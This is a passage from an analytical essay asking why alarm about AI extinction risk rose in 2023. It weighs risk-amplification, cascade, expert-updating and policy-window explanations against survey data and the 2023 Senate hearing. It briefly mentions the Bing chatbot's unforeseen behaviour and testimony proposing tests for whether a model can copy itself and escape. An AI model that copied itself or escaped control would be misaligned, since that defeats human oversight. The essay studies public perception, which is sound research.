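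Some direct evidence supports two of these. Schwarz (2024), cited in Kim and Jung's *How Generative AI Went From Innovation to Risk* (2025), studied 501 of the most-viewed YouTube videos about AI and found that people were more likely to watch and comment on those that emphasised threats to society. The evidence on dispute comes from *Agency Communication, Community Outrage, and Perception of Risk* (Sandman, Miller and colleagues, 1993), in which people read invented news stories about a local hazard. They rated the risk higher when the story described a public meeting full of distrust and controversy. But that dispute was between citizens and an agency, and a dispute among scientists might have a different effect.

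Kasperson and colleagues propose four pathways for the second stage, in which society responds to the risk. First, people apply their values and use mental shortcuts, including the availability heuristic. Second, political and social groups bring the risk into their conflicts with one another. Third, some events carry a strong signal about the future. Fourth, a place or technology can acquire a stigma, so that people avoid it, as they avoided Love Canal. The first pathway overlaps with Kuran and Sunstein's availability cascade. The third is what the framework adds to explanations of the 2023 surge.

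### What makes an event a signal

Paul Slovic, a psychologist who helped develop the framework, had earlier developed the idea of signal value in "Perception of Risk", a 1987 article in Science. An event has high signal value if it suggests that a new risk has appeared, or that a known risk is more serious than people had thought and different in kind. A train crash may kill many people but cause little public disturbance, because people know roughly how trains work and why they crash. A small accident in a nuclear reactor or a genetics laboratory can cause great concern, because people take it to mean that the operators don't understand the system and that worse accidents will follow.

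Kasperson and colleagues listed five kinds of event with potentially high signal value and the message each might convey. Each kind has a rough counterpart in 2023.

| Event on the 1988 list | What people may conclude | Nearest counterpart in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| A report that chlorofluorocarbons are depleting the ozone layer | A new and possibly catastrophic risk has emerged | GPT-4's release |
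| Regulators or company officials resign in "conscience" | The managers are concealing the risks | Hinton's departure from Google |
| Scientists dispute the validity of an epidemiological study | The experts do not understand the hazard | The public quarrel among AI scientists |
| Pollution spreads beyond a hazardous waste site | The managers are not in control | The Bing chatbot's behaviour |
| Regulators call a contaminant a very low risk compared with others | The managers do not care about the people at risk | Yann LeCun's dismissal of the fear |

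GPT-4's release fits this view awkwardly. Kasperson and colleagues define a risk event as a manifestation of the risk, such as an accident, a leak or the discovery of pollution. The ozone report met that definition without anyone being injured, because it described damage that was already happening. GPT-4's release harmed nobody directly, and the news was that the model did well in examinations, which is a sign of danger only to someone who already thinks that more capable systems are harder to control. Many readers would have needed somebody to make that connection, and the pause letter did so two weeks later by calling for a halt to training systems more powerful than GPT-4. If that is how the public came to see GPT-4 as a warning, the cascade view explains the reaction equally well.

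The Bing chatbot episode fits this view better. It was a minor failure in an unfamiliar system, and Microsoft showed that it had not foreseen the chatbot's behavior when it capped the length of conversations. The episode came in February, before the pause letter, so the involvement of famous people is less likely to explain the attention it received. However, a chatbot's declaration of love does not obviously suggest a risk of extinction, and readers could have simply concluded that Microsoft had released a bad product.

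Hinton's departure closely resembles the second entry, an official's resignation in conscience, but its message fits only loosely. Such a resignation makes people suspect that those who remain are hiding something. Hinton wanted to speak freely, which might suggest that Google's employees could not, but reporters described a warning about the whole field and no concealed evidence. The reaction may also have owed more to his fame than to his resignation, since Kasperson and colleagues observe that a prestigious source can, at least for a while, make up for a message with little factual content. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 also set off a panic, which is some evidence that resignations matter in themselves.

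The quarrel among scientists differs from the 1988 entry because eminent people disagreed about whether the danger existed, not about the validity of a particular study. This could easily have persuaded the public that nobody understood AI, but Kasperson and colleagues expect dispute to increase concern when people already fear the risk. That condition is hard to check without a measure of how many people feared AI before the spring of 2023. The match with LeCun is the weakest of the five because he led AI research at Meta and was not a regulator, and because the idea that his reassurance frightened anyone is a guess.

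The list is also broad enough that a determined reader could find matches in most years, and it is an illustration that does not measure the signal value of anything on it. Evidence from an earlier period helps a little. *The role of experts in the public perception of risk* (Neri and Cozman, 2020) applied the framework to Twitter posts about AI from 2007 to 2018. It found that the risk people associated with AI was mostly existential, and that this image became popular after the fourth quarter of 2014. The image came from experts' public statements, since there had been no disaster. Stephen Hawking, for example, warned in December 2014 that AI could end humanity.

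The 2014 episode supports the idea that experts are powerful amplification stations, but cascade theory also describes people adopting a fear because Hawking expressed it. The amplification framework better explains why the later surge went so much further. In 2014 the experts were talking about machines that did not exist, while in 2023 they could point to one that the public had heard of and could try. On this reading, neither GPT-4's signal nor the experts' warnings would have been enough alone.

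### News and public comments in South Korea

Kim and Jung applied the framework directly to the period of the surge. They collected 56,468 news articles that mentioned "generative AI", published between January 2023 and June 2024 by 115 outlets on Naver, South Korea's largest news portal. They also collected 68,393 readers' comments, taking up to ten per article, ranked by likes minus dislikes. They split the articles into about 1.8 million sentences, dropped the shortest comments, and used a language model to group texts with similar meanings into topics.

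The largest topics in the news were about business: how companies were adopting AI, robots, new products, the chip makers Samsung and SK Hynix, and the stock market. Commenters wrote most about short selling, smartphones, internet companies, the regulation of games, losses on cryptocurrencies, and electric and self-driving cars. One commenter compared ChatGPT to the film Terminator, but none of the leading topics in either group was about AI escaping human control. But the six largest news topics cover only about 12% of the sentences, and the six largest comment topics about 26% of the comments, so a smaller topic could have been about loss of control.

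Kim and Jung next measured how closely each topic resembled 22 risks of generative AI that earlier researchers had identified. They used cosine similarity, which compares two texts after a model has turned each into a list of numbers. A score near 1 means the texts are very close in meaning, and Kim and Jung treated scores below 0.5 as too weak to be meaningful.

| Rank | News articles | Comments |
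|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cybersecurity (0.576) | Misuse (0.507) |
| 2 | Misuse (0.558) | Industry disruption (0.506) |
| 3 | Industry disruption (0.518) | Governance (0.492) |
| 4 | Governance (0.510) | Labour market (0.483) |
| 5 | Hallucination (0.508) | Leakage of sensitive information (0.482) |

They conclude that the media and the public perceived the risks differently, with journalists emphasising cybersecurity and commenters more concerned about misuse and jobs. They argue that news coverage amplified risks but had a limited effect on the comments. This would count against any theory in which the public simply absorbs the media's fears. It agrees with a 2001 report to Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), in which researchers described the public as "sophisticated users of the media" who combine news with their own experience.

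The gap is smaller than the conclusion suggests. Three of the top five risks are the same in both columns, and only two of the comment scores reach 0.5. Kim and Jung acknowledge that they had no objective measure of amplification and that news agendas shape the comments people leave under articles.

The study is more limited as evidence about extinction, which is not among its 22 risks. The nearest is "governance", which includes problems with human control over AI but also the fragmentation of data. The results also combine 18 months, so they cannot show whether Koreans became more afraid of extinction after GPT-4 or the pause letter. The study does show that heavy coverage of generative AI need not give the public the same worries as journalists. A review of earlier surveys in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) likewise found that most people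 worry more about concrete problems such as job losses than about existential risk.

Bryce, Dowling and colleagues (2025), in *Media amplification under the floodlight*, warn that collecting articles by a single keyword can also exaggerate an issue's importance, because many of the articles may not be about risk. They searched instead for general words such as "harm" and "uncertainty", gathered 271,854 US news articles from 2000 to 2021, and identified 14 signal events that stood out from ordinary risk news. Coverage of COVID-19 was so heavy that it reduced coverage of other risks. A similar search covering 2023 would show whether AI coverage stood out from coverage of other risks or only from earlier, sparser coverage of AI.

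### Can the framework be wrong?

Critics complain that the framework can accommodate almost any result, because researchers can interpret alarm after an event as amplification of the risk and a lack of alarm as attenuation. Personal experience and conversations with friends can each frighten people or reassure them. Bryce and colleagues note that researchers still lack clear criteria for deciding whether amplification has occurred.

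Another complaint is that calling a risk "amplified" seems to imply that it has a correct size, which people have exaggerated. Kasperson and colleagues denied this in 1988, writing that "there is no such thing as 'true' (absolute) and 'distorted' (socially determined) risk." But they began by asking why the public reacts so strongly to events that technical experts consider minor, which in practice makes the experts' assessment the standard. The anthropologist Steve Rayner objected that the framework treats expert opinion as correct and everyone else's as a distortion of it. A researcher writing for the James Hutton Institute, a Scottish research centre, summarised the difficulty as "louder or riskier", meaning that it is unclear whether the noise about a risk has grown or the risk itself.

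Amplification is harder to judge for AI extinction risk than for Three Mile Island, where experts could measure the radiation and estimate the deaths. Nobody can do that for AI, and the experts whose judgment might serve as a baseline were among the people raising the alarm. Calling the 2023 reaction "amplified" therefore assumes a view of how dangerous AI is.

Defenders reply that critics expect too much of the framework. Kasperson, Webler and colleagues (2022), in *The social amplification of risk framework*, say that it is "not a predictive theory" and that researchers should use it to organise evidence and find hypotheses to test separately. Some supporters have also dropped the idea of a correct baseline and instead study how different groups explain one another's reactions. This is a reasonable defence of the framework as a research tool. But a framework that makes no predictions cannot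 explain 2023 better than cascade theory does, so only specific claims drawn from it can compete with that theory.

Burns, Slovic and colleagues tested several such claims in *Incorporating Structural Models Into Research on the Social Amplification of Risk* (1993). Four of the researchers had helped write the 1988 paper. They chose 108 events reported in the New York Times, mostly in North America between 1976 and 1987, including plane crashes, chemical leaks and injuries from vaccines. Three scientists rated the physical damage, and the researchers used a news database to measure follow-up coverage. Students read a short description of each event and rated how incompetently the managers seemed to be handling that kind of risk, how much future danger the event implied, and how willing they would be to act. Twelve specialists judged the political and economic impact.

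The team then estimated how strongly each factor affected the others. An effect of 0.5 means that raising one factor by one standard deviation raises the other by half a standard deviation. The students' response had an effect of 0.50 on an event's impact, and media coverage had an effect of 0.32. The number of casualties had no detectable direct effect on the students' response. On a scale from 0 to 8, their willingness to act scored 1.15 after a road collision that killed five people and 5.08 after news of the pesticide EDB in flour and pancake mixes. When the researchers included indirect effects, perceived incompetence had a larger effect on an event's impact (0.23) than casualties did (0.17).

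They repeated the exercise with new students and new specialists. The general pattern held, but many of the numbers changed. Multiplying the new estimates along each path gives a total effect of about 0.30 for both casualties and perceived incompetence. The studies therefore support the claim that people respond more to what an event implies than to how many people it hurt. Support for the claim that perceived incompetence affects society more than casualties do depends on the sample.

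These results make it less surprising that GPT-4 could cause alarm without hurting anyone, but they do not show that it did. All 108 events were accidents, injuries or reports of danger, and none was the launch of a popular product. The students also reported only what they intended to do. The researchers could not test the link that matters most for 2023, which is whether media coverage changes how people perceive a risk, because many students may have known of an event only from the description they were given. In their 2022 review, Kasperson and colleagues observe that researchers still put more effort into measuring coverage than into finding out how it affects people.

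### What the view predicts

On this view, attention should follow surprising or troubling news, even when nobody famous is involved. The Bing episode should therefore have raised attention to AI's dangers before the pause letter existed, whereas a cascade would have needed people to start it. A stronger model that behaved as expected should have caused little alarm. Both theories lead to the same prediction about the letter and the extinction statement, because prestigious sources also count as amplifiers in the framework.

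They also agree that most people learned about extinction from the news and from one another, since hardly anyone had direct experience of the danger. But the framework treats personal experience as a separate influence, which can reassure people, as with driving, or alarm them, as with tornadoes. Experience with AI may be mostly reassuring. *Between AI fear and digital agency*, a survey experiment with 1,800 people, found that those who were comfortable with technology saw less risk in generative AI, and that unfamiliarity was associated with more fear. If the same applies to extinction, regular ChatGPT users should be calmer than non-users who follow the same news. Cascade theory gives no clear reason to expect this difference.

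Under the framework, how long concern lasts should depend partly on coverage, as the availability heuristic also implies, but some effects outlast the headlines. *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently?* describes a case in which heavy coverage of genetically modified food made people see more risk and less benefit in it. Their sense of risk declined as the coverage did, but their view of the benefits stayed low for at least a year. After 2023, fear of extinction might likewise fade while new regulations and distrust of AI companies remain. The framework and the informational cascade model also differ on how easily alarm can be undone, as Weinberg's remark suggests. A little reassuring evidence can be enough in an informational cascade, while under the framework reassurance should work poorly.

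On this view, the crisis at OpenAI in November 2023 should have increased concern. The board did not look in control when it dismissed its chief executive and took him back within five days, even though the crisis revealed nothing obvious about what AI could do. *The social amplification of risk and low-level radiation* (Kasperson, 2012) gives distrust of institutions and their managers an important part in amplifying risk, and perceived incompetence was among the best predictors of the students' response in 1993. Cascade theory predicts the direction of the change less firmly. Pollsters would need to measure several attitudes separately, because one event can move them in opposite directions. In a small survey reported in *Chernobyl's Effects on the Perceived Risks of Nuclear Power* (McDaniels, 1988), people dreaded nuclear power more after the accident but rated the severity of its risks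 lower.

Both theories allow opinion to split into camps. Kasperson and colleagues expect friends and coworkers to interpret a risk according to their shared values, and partisans to become more fixed in their views once the risk becomes part of a political conflict. The theories differ on how critics' objections affect everyone else. In a cascade, someone who openly disagrees should weaken the alarm by supplying contrary evidence. Under the amplification framework, people take the dispute as a sign that nobody understands the technology, so LeCun's objections could have made an already worried public more worried.

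Researchers can use cascade theory to calculate how often a crowd would be right under stated assumptions, but the framework offers no comparable figure for judging whether the shift was justified. According to the 2022 review, researchers who applied it to the US opioid crisis found that they could not use it to judge whether society's response had been appropriate. Reacting to a signal can be reasonable, however, because a small failure in a poorly understood system can be good evidence that worse failures will follow. If GPT-4 was evidence of that kind, the people who became alarmed had learned something about AI, and amplification mainly affected how many people heard about it.

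## The view that experts updated on evidence they could see for themselves

Cascade theory allows that people can become alarmed together without copying one another. When everyone responds alike to new information, Kuran and Sunstein expect "a sudden collective shift by independent actors" and no cascade. The event that causes such a shift is called a common shock. When it starts to rain, for example, everyone in a street puts up an umbrella within a minute or so, and would do so even if they couldn't see each other. On this view, ChatGPT and GPT-4 were the common shock. AI researchers could judge better than most people what the new systems meant, and many of them reached the same conclusion in the same few months.

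### Why a shock and a cascade can look the same

Independent people can change their minds at different times, so a gradual shift in opinion is not enough to identify a cascade. One researcher might try a new model on the day it comes out and another a month later, and they might need to see anywhere from one striking answer to fifty before changing their minds. This complicates the simple test suggested by Kuran and Sunstein's contrast, in which independent people all move at once and a cascade builds up gradually.

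Suppose researchers voice alarm only by copying others, so that those still silent speak up at a rate proportional to F, the share who have already spoken. F then grows at the rate rF(1 − F), where r is the strength of the influence. The solution is F = 1 / (1 + e^(−r(t − m))), where t is time and m is the date by which half have spoken. F rises slowly at first, then faster, and then levels off.

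Now suppose that each researcher studies the evidence alone, without copying anyone, and speaks when ready, so that the dates form a bell-shaped distribution around m. If that distribution is logistic, the share who have spoken by time t follows the same formula as it does with copying, so counting signatures by date cannot distinguish the two groups. With r at 0.1 per day, for example, both go from 10% to 90% in 44 days.

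If researchers were responding to the AI systems themselves, their private opinions should have changed along with their public statements, and the change should have followed the systems' releases more closely than it followed colleagues' announcements. Their estimates of how soon machines will match people should also have moved more than their estimates of extinction risk, because a model's success in examinations is good evidence about the first but much weaker evidence about the second. In an informational cascade about extinction, by contrast, researchers' private estimates of extinction risk should have risen, because that was the risk their colleagues were warning about.

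### What Hinton and Bengio said changed their minds

Hinton said in May 2023 that he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether machines would become more intelligent than people, according to Fortune (2023). In *The godfather of AI*, Lazarus (2023) asked him what had changed, and he named PaLM, a Google language model that could explain why a joke was funny. "That shocked me," he said. For 49 of his 50 years in the field he had believed that brains were better than the systems he was building, and he had more or less ignored the danger of extinction.

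Hinton gave similar reasons at a conference two days after the New York Times reported his departure. Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* reports that he said models like GPT-4 were beginning to do commonsense reasoning and held a thousand times as much knowledge as a person, despite having far fewer connections than a brain. He added that anything one copy of a model learns is available to all the others, whereas people have to teach each other slowly.

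Only part of this evidence was new. The joke and GPT-4's reasoning were observations of recent systems, but long before 2023 computers could copy each other's stored data. Hinton's argument about copying relied on that fact, which he had come to think important, presumably because the models now contained knowledge worth copying.

Hinton's evidence also doesn't fully fit the idea of a common shock, because he saw some of it as an insider. He told Lazarus that Google had had chatbots for a long time and had chosen not to release them. What he saw there was closer to a private signal, which still supports the claim that he judged for himself.

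Hinton told Lazarus that "many people think" AI will soon be smarter than humans, and that he regularly talked to Ilya Sutskever, his former student and OpenAI's chief scientist, who was "quite concerned". He did not say that their views had changed his mind. He also saw no chance of a pause, because he thought China would not stop, so he had not simply adopted the position of the pause letter. Popular Science's *‘Godfather of AI’ quits Google to talk openly about the dangers* reports that he told Google in March of his decision to quit. The letter is unlikely to have caused that decision because it became news only on 29 March, although its organisers had been approaching experts for weeks by then.

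Bengio's change of mind began with ChatGPT. TIME describes his reaction as "visceral" and says he needed all winter and much of the spring to adjust to how quickly AI could surpass people. His delay illustrates how an independent response to a shock can be gradual. In his August 2023 essay *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio tried to explain why leading researchers disagreed so sharply. He wrote that his field's results had long "seemed so far from human capabilities" that he did not think about their misuse, and that he had paid too little attention to the possibility of losing control.

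In his other writing from that year, he referred more openly to what colleagues thought. Bengio (2023), in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, listed his main reasons for taking the risk seriously. The first was that "many experts agree" that superhuman capabilities could arise within a few years. The next was the advantage of digital machines over biological ones, which is close to Hinton's argument. He also argued that even a small probability of catastrophe deserves attention when the stakes are this large, which is a principle for making decisions, not evidence about AI. Bengio said he had been hearing arguments from many people and would like someone to convince him that he need not worry.

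Bengio had advised on the pause letter and signed it more than a month before Hinton announced his departure. A DeepLearning.AI newsletter, *Bengio, Too, Anxious About AI Risks*, nevertheless said that Bengio had "followed" Hinton in voicing his anxiety publicly. Someone who read only the newsletter would have thought that one scientist was copying the other.

Both men gave mainly technical reasons, although Bengio also relied on other experts for the crucial question of timing. But they are famous partly because they changed their minds, so they may be unlike most AI researchers.

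### What researchers said anonymously before and after

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, asked large numbers of AI researchers almost identical questions before and after the surge. Its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) went to people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and closed on 3 August 2022, about four months before ChatGPT was released. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a repeat of the survey in October 2023, several months after the pause letter and the extinction statement. The repeat added four more conferences and journals and offered respondents $50.

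The main extinction question was about the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. Another version covered the same outcomes, but only if they resulted from people's inability to control advanced AI. Each respondent saw only one version. Everyone was also asked to suppose that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad.

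| | June–August 2022 | October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers contacted | About 4,271 | 18,459 |
| Replies | 738 (17%) | 2,778 (15%) |
| Extinction or similar, from AI advances | Median 5%, mean 15.7% | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Extinction or similar, from inability to control AI | Median 10%, mean 20.5% | Median 10%, mean 19.4% |
| Extremely bad long-run outcome | Median 5%, mean 14% | Median 5%, mean 9% |
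| Gave an extremely bad outcome at least 10% | 48% | 38% |
| Wanted society to give AI safety research higher priority | 69% | 70% |
| Even chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 2060 | 2047 |

Researchers' anonymous estimates of the probability of extinction hardly changed between 2022 and 2023, despite the surge of attention to the risk. The comparison is imprecise because only 149 people answered the main extinction question in 2022, compared with 1,321 in 2023. The spread of the answers implies a margin of error of about four percentage points on the change in the mean, so a small rise could have gone unnoticed, but not a large one. The average probability researchers gave to an extremely bad outcome fell to 9%, the same as in 2016.

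The date by which researchers saw an even chance of machines outperforming people at every task moved 13 years closer in 14 months, after moving by only one year between 2016 and 2022. This is the pattern to expect if researchers were learning about capabilities rather than absorbing one another's fear of extinction.

People can become more alarmed when they expect a catastrophe sooner, even if they think it no more likely. Hinton told Lazarus that until very recently the risks had seemed "a long way off". In 2022, a researcher might have put the chance of catastrophe at 5% and seen it as a problem for the next generation. In 2023, she might still have put it at 5% but expected to face it during her own career. She would then have had a reason to sign the extinction statement even though her estimate of the risk had not risen.

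### How far the survey numbers can be trusted

The wording of a question can change forecasts by decades. Grace and colleagues also asked when machines would be able to do every occupation, which sounds much like every task, but the date for an even chance was 69 years later, in 2116. For every task, some respondents named the year by which they saw a 50% chance, and their answers put the date 17 years away. Others gave the probability for particular years, and their answers implied a date 34 years away. Both were sooner than the 37 years in the combined 2022 forecast, so the shift toward earlier dates does not depend on the method.

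The extinction questions have similar problems. The version about losing control covers only some of the ways AI could cause extinction, so its probability should be no higher than the general version's, yet its median was twice as high in both years. In a separate study by Karger and colleagues (2023), college graduates gave estimates of AI's existential risk that differed almost a millionfold depending on how the researchers asked. The lower figures came from people who had first read the odds of other rare events, such as death by lightning.

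This is a good reason to distrust 5% as a measurement of the danger. It is a weaker objection to comparing the two years, because the extinction questions had the same wording in both and probably distorted the answers similarly. The question about outcomes is also vaguer than headlines suggested. Grace (2022) added the explicit extinction questions because she had come to see "extremely bad" as ambiguous, and even those questions include permanent disempowerment, which people might survive.

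Most of the researchers contacted did not reply, and worried researchers could well have been keener to take part. Scientific American criticized the survey in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. But the invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that the median was also 5% among respondents who had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines, so the participation of committed worriers cannot explain that figure. Selection could also work in the other direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may overrepresent people who are optimistic about AI's potential. Surveying a wider pool in 2023 seems to have made little difference, because respondents from the original two conferences gave answers very similar to everyone else's where Grace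 and colleagues checked.

### When a belief is old and its disclosure is new

The surveys help to check the campaigners' claim that researchers had been hiding their concern. If they had, many signatures in 2023 only disclosed an existing belief. Kuran and Sunstein suggest a secret ballot as the standard for detecting preference falsification, and the surveys come close to one. In the 2022 AI Impacts survey, which promised anonymity, almost half of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, although a quarter gave it no chance. The share who wanted more priority for safety research rose from 49% in 2016 to 69% in 2022, then by only one point during the year of the surge.

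Disclosure can also spread in a cascade. Kuran and Sunstein draw on threshold models, in which each person acts once enough others have. For example, five researchers might all privately put the risk at 10%. If the first will say so whatever the others do, the second will speak after one person has, the third after two, and so on, then all five end up speaking. If the first is slightly more cautious and needs one other person to speak before she does, nobody speaks, even though all five hold the same beliefs as before.

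Outsiders therefore cannot infer from years of silence that researchers were unworried, or from many sudden warnings that they had just become worried. A single dissenter can greatly reduce conformity. Kuran and Sunstein cite Solomon Asch's experiments, in which people matched the lengths of lines after hearing others give obviously wrong answers. A third also answered wrongly when the others were unanimous, but fewer than 1% did when one person dissented.

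In a disclosure cascade, unlike an informational one, the public learns something from each person who speaks up. Carol, the third person in the earlier worked example, ignores her own evidence and so adds nothing to what others know. A researcher who speaks up because it has become safe follows her colleagues only in deciding to speak, since she had already formed the opinion she reveals.

Hinton gave some evidence for this mechanism when he told Lazarus that working for any organisation brings "inevitable self-censorship". But his own case fits it poorly, because he and Bengio both described recent beliefs rather than a long-held fear they had been hiding. Disclosure is more plausible for less famous signatories, but nobody has compared individual researchers' anonymous answers from 2022 with what they signed in 2023. Bengio and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety agreed to be named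 as respondents to Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey, but their answers remain anonymous.

"Worried" may also be too strong a word for many respondents. Someone who has barely thought about a question and types 5% when asked has not been hiding a conviction. The surveys also don't show where the belief came from. The median was already 5% in 2016, less than two years after Stephen Hawking's widely reported warning, and earlier copying could have helped produce it.

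### The case that experts were following one another

AI researchers read each other's papers, train each other's students and meet at the same conferences, so few can have judged the evidence in isolation. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those least familiar with the central ideas of AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. The arguments may have persuaded people who encountered them, or people who were already concerned may have sought them out. Spending time among worried colleagues would also produce this correlation.

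Hinton and Bengio also explained their changes of mind after the fact, to journalists and readers who wanted reasons. Scientists rarely like to admit, even to themselves, that they followed the crowd, and anyone who had done so in the spring of 2023 could easily have cited GPT-4 afterwards. So technical reasons are weaker evidence of independent judgment than they seem. A forecast written down before colleagues had spoken would be stronger evidence.

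Even the 13-year shift is open to this doubt. Researchers answering in October 2023 had spent months reading that AI was advancing alarmingly fast, and "many experts agree" was the first of Bengio's own reasons. In the earlier six-year period, the forecast moved by only one year, even though GPT-3, a large advance, was released in 2020. The larger shift means either that the evidence of 2022 and 2023 was exceptional or that researchers were paying much more attention to it than usual.

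Forecasts for more specific tasks changed less. Grace and colleagues asked about 32 such tasks in both years, and on average the expected dates moved only one year closer, with 11 of them moving further away. Researchers already expected most of these tasks within a decade, so the dates had less room to move. But a sceptic could say that people revised the grandest and vaguest forecast most because it best reflected the mood.

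Surveys taken 14 months apart cannot show whether experts updated on evidence they saw for themselves. A frequently updated forecasting series might show whether expected dates jumped in the week GPT-4 appeared or in the week after the pause letter, provided the forecasters were not also reacting to each other.

The extinction estimates are harder to explain as copying. If researchers had adopted their colleagues' beliefs wholesale, the belief those colleagues publicised most should have spread, but it did not spread in the anonymous answers. Most respondents were not simply joining the public's alarm either, since 55% of those asked in 2023 thought that people's concerns about future risks from AI were largely or almost entirely due to misunderstandings of AI research. The surveys are therefore strong evidence against an informational cascade about extinction among researchers as a whole,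 but they do not show how much researchers influenced one another's timelines or willingness to speak.

### What the view predicts

If experts were updating on what they saw AI systems do, their attention and forecasts should jump when a surprisingly capable model appears, and sooner for those with early access. A famous person's signature should barely change the views of people who have already studied the evidence, although it may encourage them to speak. The public would show the same pattern only if people learned from the technology directly, in which case using ChatGPT should have changed minds even among people who followed no news about AI risk.

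On this view, concern should last as long as the evidence behind it stands, even if media coverage fades. It should grow if later models improve faster than expected and shrink if progress stalls. A single reassuring opinion should have little effect, because each expert has their own reasons for concern and does not depend on a small amount of public evidence.

If this view is right, the crisis at OpenAI in November 2023 should have changed experts' estimates very little, because a dispute over who ran the company revealed almost nothing about what AI could do. Experts whose estimates depended on how responsibly companies would behave had some reason to revise them. A large change among the other experts would be evidence against the view.

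When people interpret shared evidence in the same way, their opinions should gradually converge, but people who start with different assumptions can look at the same AI model and stay far apart. The surveys showed no convergence on extinction, as the middle half of answers to the main question spanned 19 percentage points in both years.

This view gives more reason than cascade theory does to think the shift was justified. Suppose again that each person's evidence is right 70% of the time, and that ten people report theirs honestly and independently. If seven are alarmed and three reassured, the probability that the risk is real is 97%, compared with 75% in a cascade of any size. For ten researchers who all reacted to GPT-4, the probability would fall between the two, because they could all have misread the model in the same way.

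## The view that governments acted because a political opening appeared

Governments can act suddenly even when few people have changed their minds. An official may have had a proposal ready for years and been waiting for ministers to take an interest in the subject. On this view, the hearings, orders and summit of 2023 took place because ChatGPT and the warnings that followed made politicians want to show that they were acting on AI. This did not require politicians or their voters to believe that AI could cause extinction.

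### Problems, proposals and politics

The political scientist John Kingdon developed the best-known version of this idea in his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. He started from the "garbage can" model, a 1972 theory of how organisations make decisions. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) describes the theory as treating problems, solutions and decision makers as largely independent of one another, with organisations full of "solutions looking for issues to which they might be an answer".

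Kingdon divided policymaking into three streams. In the problem stream, officials decide that some condition needs action, often after an accident or heavy press coverage. In the policy stream, specialists draft and revise proposals, sometimes for decades. The politics stream consists of elections, changes of government, pressure from organised groups and officials' sense of the national mood. Occasionally a pressing problem, a workable proposal and willing politicians are present at once. Kingdon called this a policy window, and DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis stress that it may stay open only briefly. People he called policy entrepreneurs watch for these windows and use them to push proposals they already favour.

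Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) point out that somebody may have to prepare solutions in advance, because politicians often move on to another problem before anyone can design one. They add that most political openings close before anyone can use them.

In this account, public belief matters mainly through officials' sense of the national mood, which can be wrong. A senator who sees AI in the news every day may conclude that voters want action without knowing whether they fear extinction, fake videos or unemployment. Any of these fears is enough to justify a hearing. A policy entrepreneur therefore has an easier job than Kuran and Sunstein's availability entrepreneur, who has to persuade people that a danger exists. The Future of Life Institute tried to do both jobs in the pause letter.

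### Why policy changes in bursts

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones explained in 1993 why policy on most subjects hardly changes for years and then changes a great deal, a pattern they called punctuated equilibrium. In quiet periods, a small group of specialists and officials controls a subject. This group, which they called a policy monopoly, relies on a technical, reassuring image of the subject that gives outsiders no reason to interfere.

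American nuclear power had such a monopoly in the 1950s, when most people associated it with cheap, clean energy. Opponents broke the monopoly by emphasising safety and taking their case to new venues, including the courts, state regulators and other congressional committees. The industry was already in decline before the accident at Three Mile Island.

The underlying cause is that "attention spans are limited in governments just as they are in people" (*Essays on Policy Dynamics*). Rules that require many people to agree slow governments down further. Suppose a legislature acts only when pressure for a new law exceeds 10 on some scale. While pressure rises from 5 to 9 over several years, the legislature does nothing. When pressure rises from 9 to 11, the legislature acts, and must deal with several years of neglected problems at once. Someone who looked only at the laws would think opinion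 had changed greatly, when it had moved by two points.

Jones and Baumgartner (2005), in *A Model of Choice for Public Policy*, describe governments as processing information disproportionately, and the effect is visible in budget data. If governments responded in proportion to many independent pieces of news, yearly changes in their budgets would roughly follow a bell curve. Actual changes cluster more tightly around zero, but very large ones are also more common. Weible reports this pattern in the budgets of the United States and about two dozen other countries, and in American laws, court decisions and executive orders. A burst of official activity like that of 2023 is therefore not unusual, and mass fear need not be the cause. But the theory cannot predict which subject will produce the next burst, or when.

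### Two Senate hearings

The Senate subcommittee that questioned Sam Altman on 16 May 2023 spent very little time on extinction. According to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), the hearing opened with software imitating the voice of the chair, Richard Blumenthal, reading a speech by ChatGPT. Blumenthal then listed harms he said had already happened, including disinformation, housing discrimination and impersonation fraud. He said mass job losses were perhaps "the biggest nightmare".

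Blumenthal later quoted Altman's statement that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He suggested that Altman "may have had in mind the effect on jobs", and Altman responded by discussing jobs. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist also testifying, objected that employment was not Altman's worst fear and that Altman had not said what was. Altman then said he feared that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", but did not mention extinction.

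Senator John Kennedy was blunter, asking the witnesses to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might use the technology "to kill all of us", and to name the rules they would make. Altman proposed a licensing agency, independent audits and tests for dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model can copy itself and escape. Near the end of the hearing, Marcus said that they had "hardly talked at all about long-term risk". Altman agreed that they had mostly discussed current risks, and thought this appropriate.

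Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, listed the dangers as lost jobs, invasion of privacy, manipulation of behaviour and opinions, and damage to elections. He also asked about the pause letter. None of the three witnesses endorsed a six-month halt to training, although one of them, Marcus, had signed the letter.

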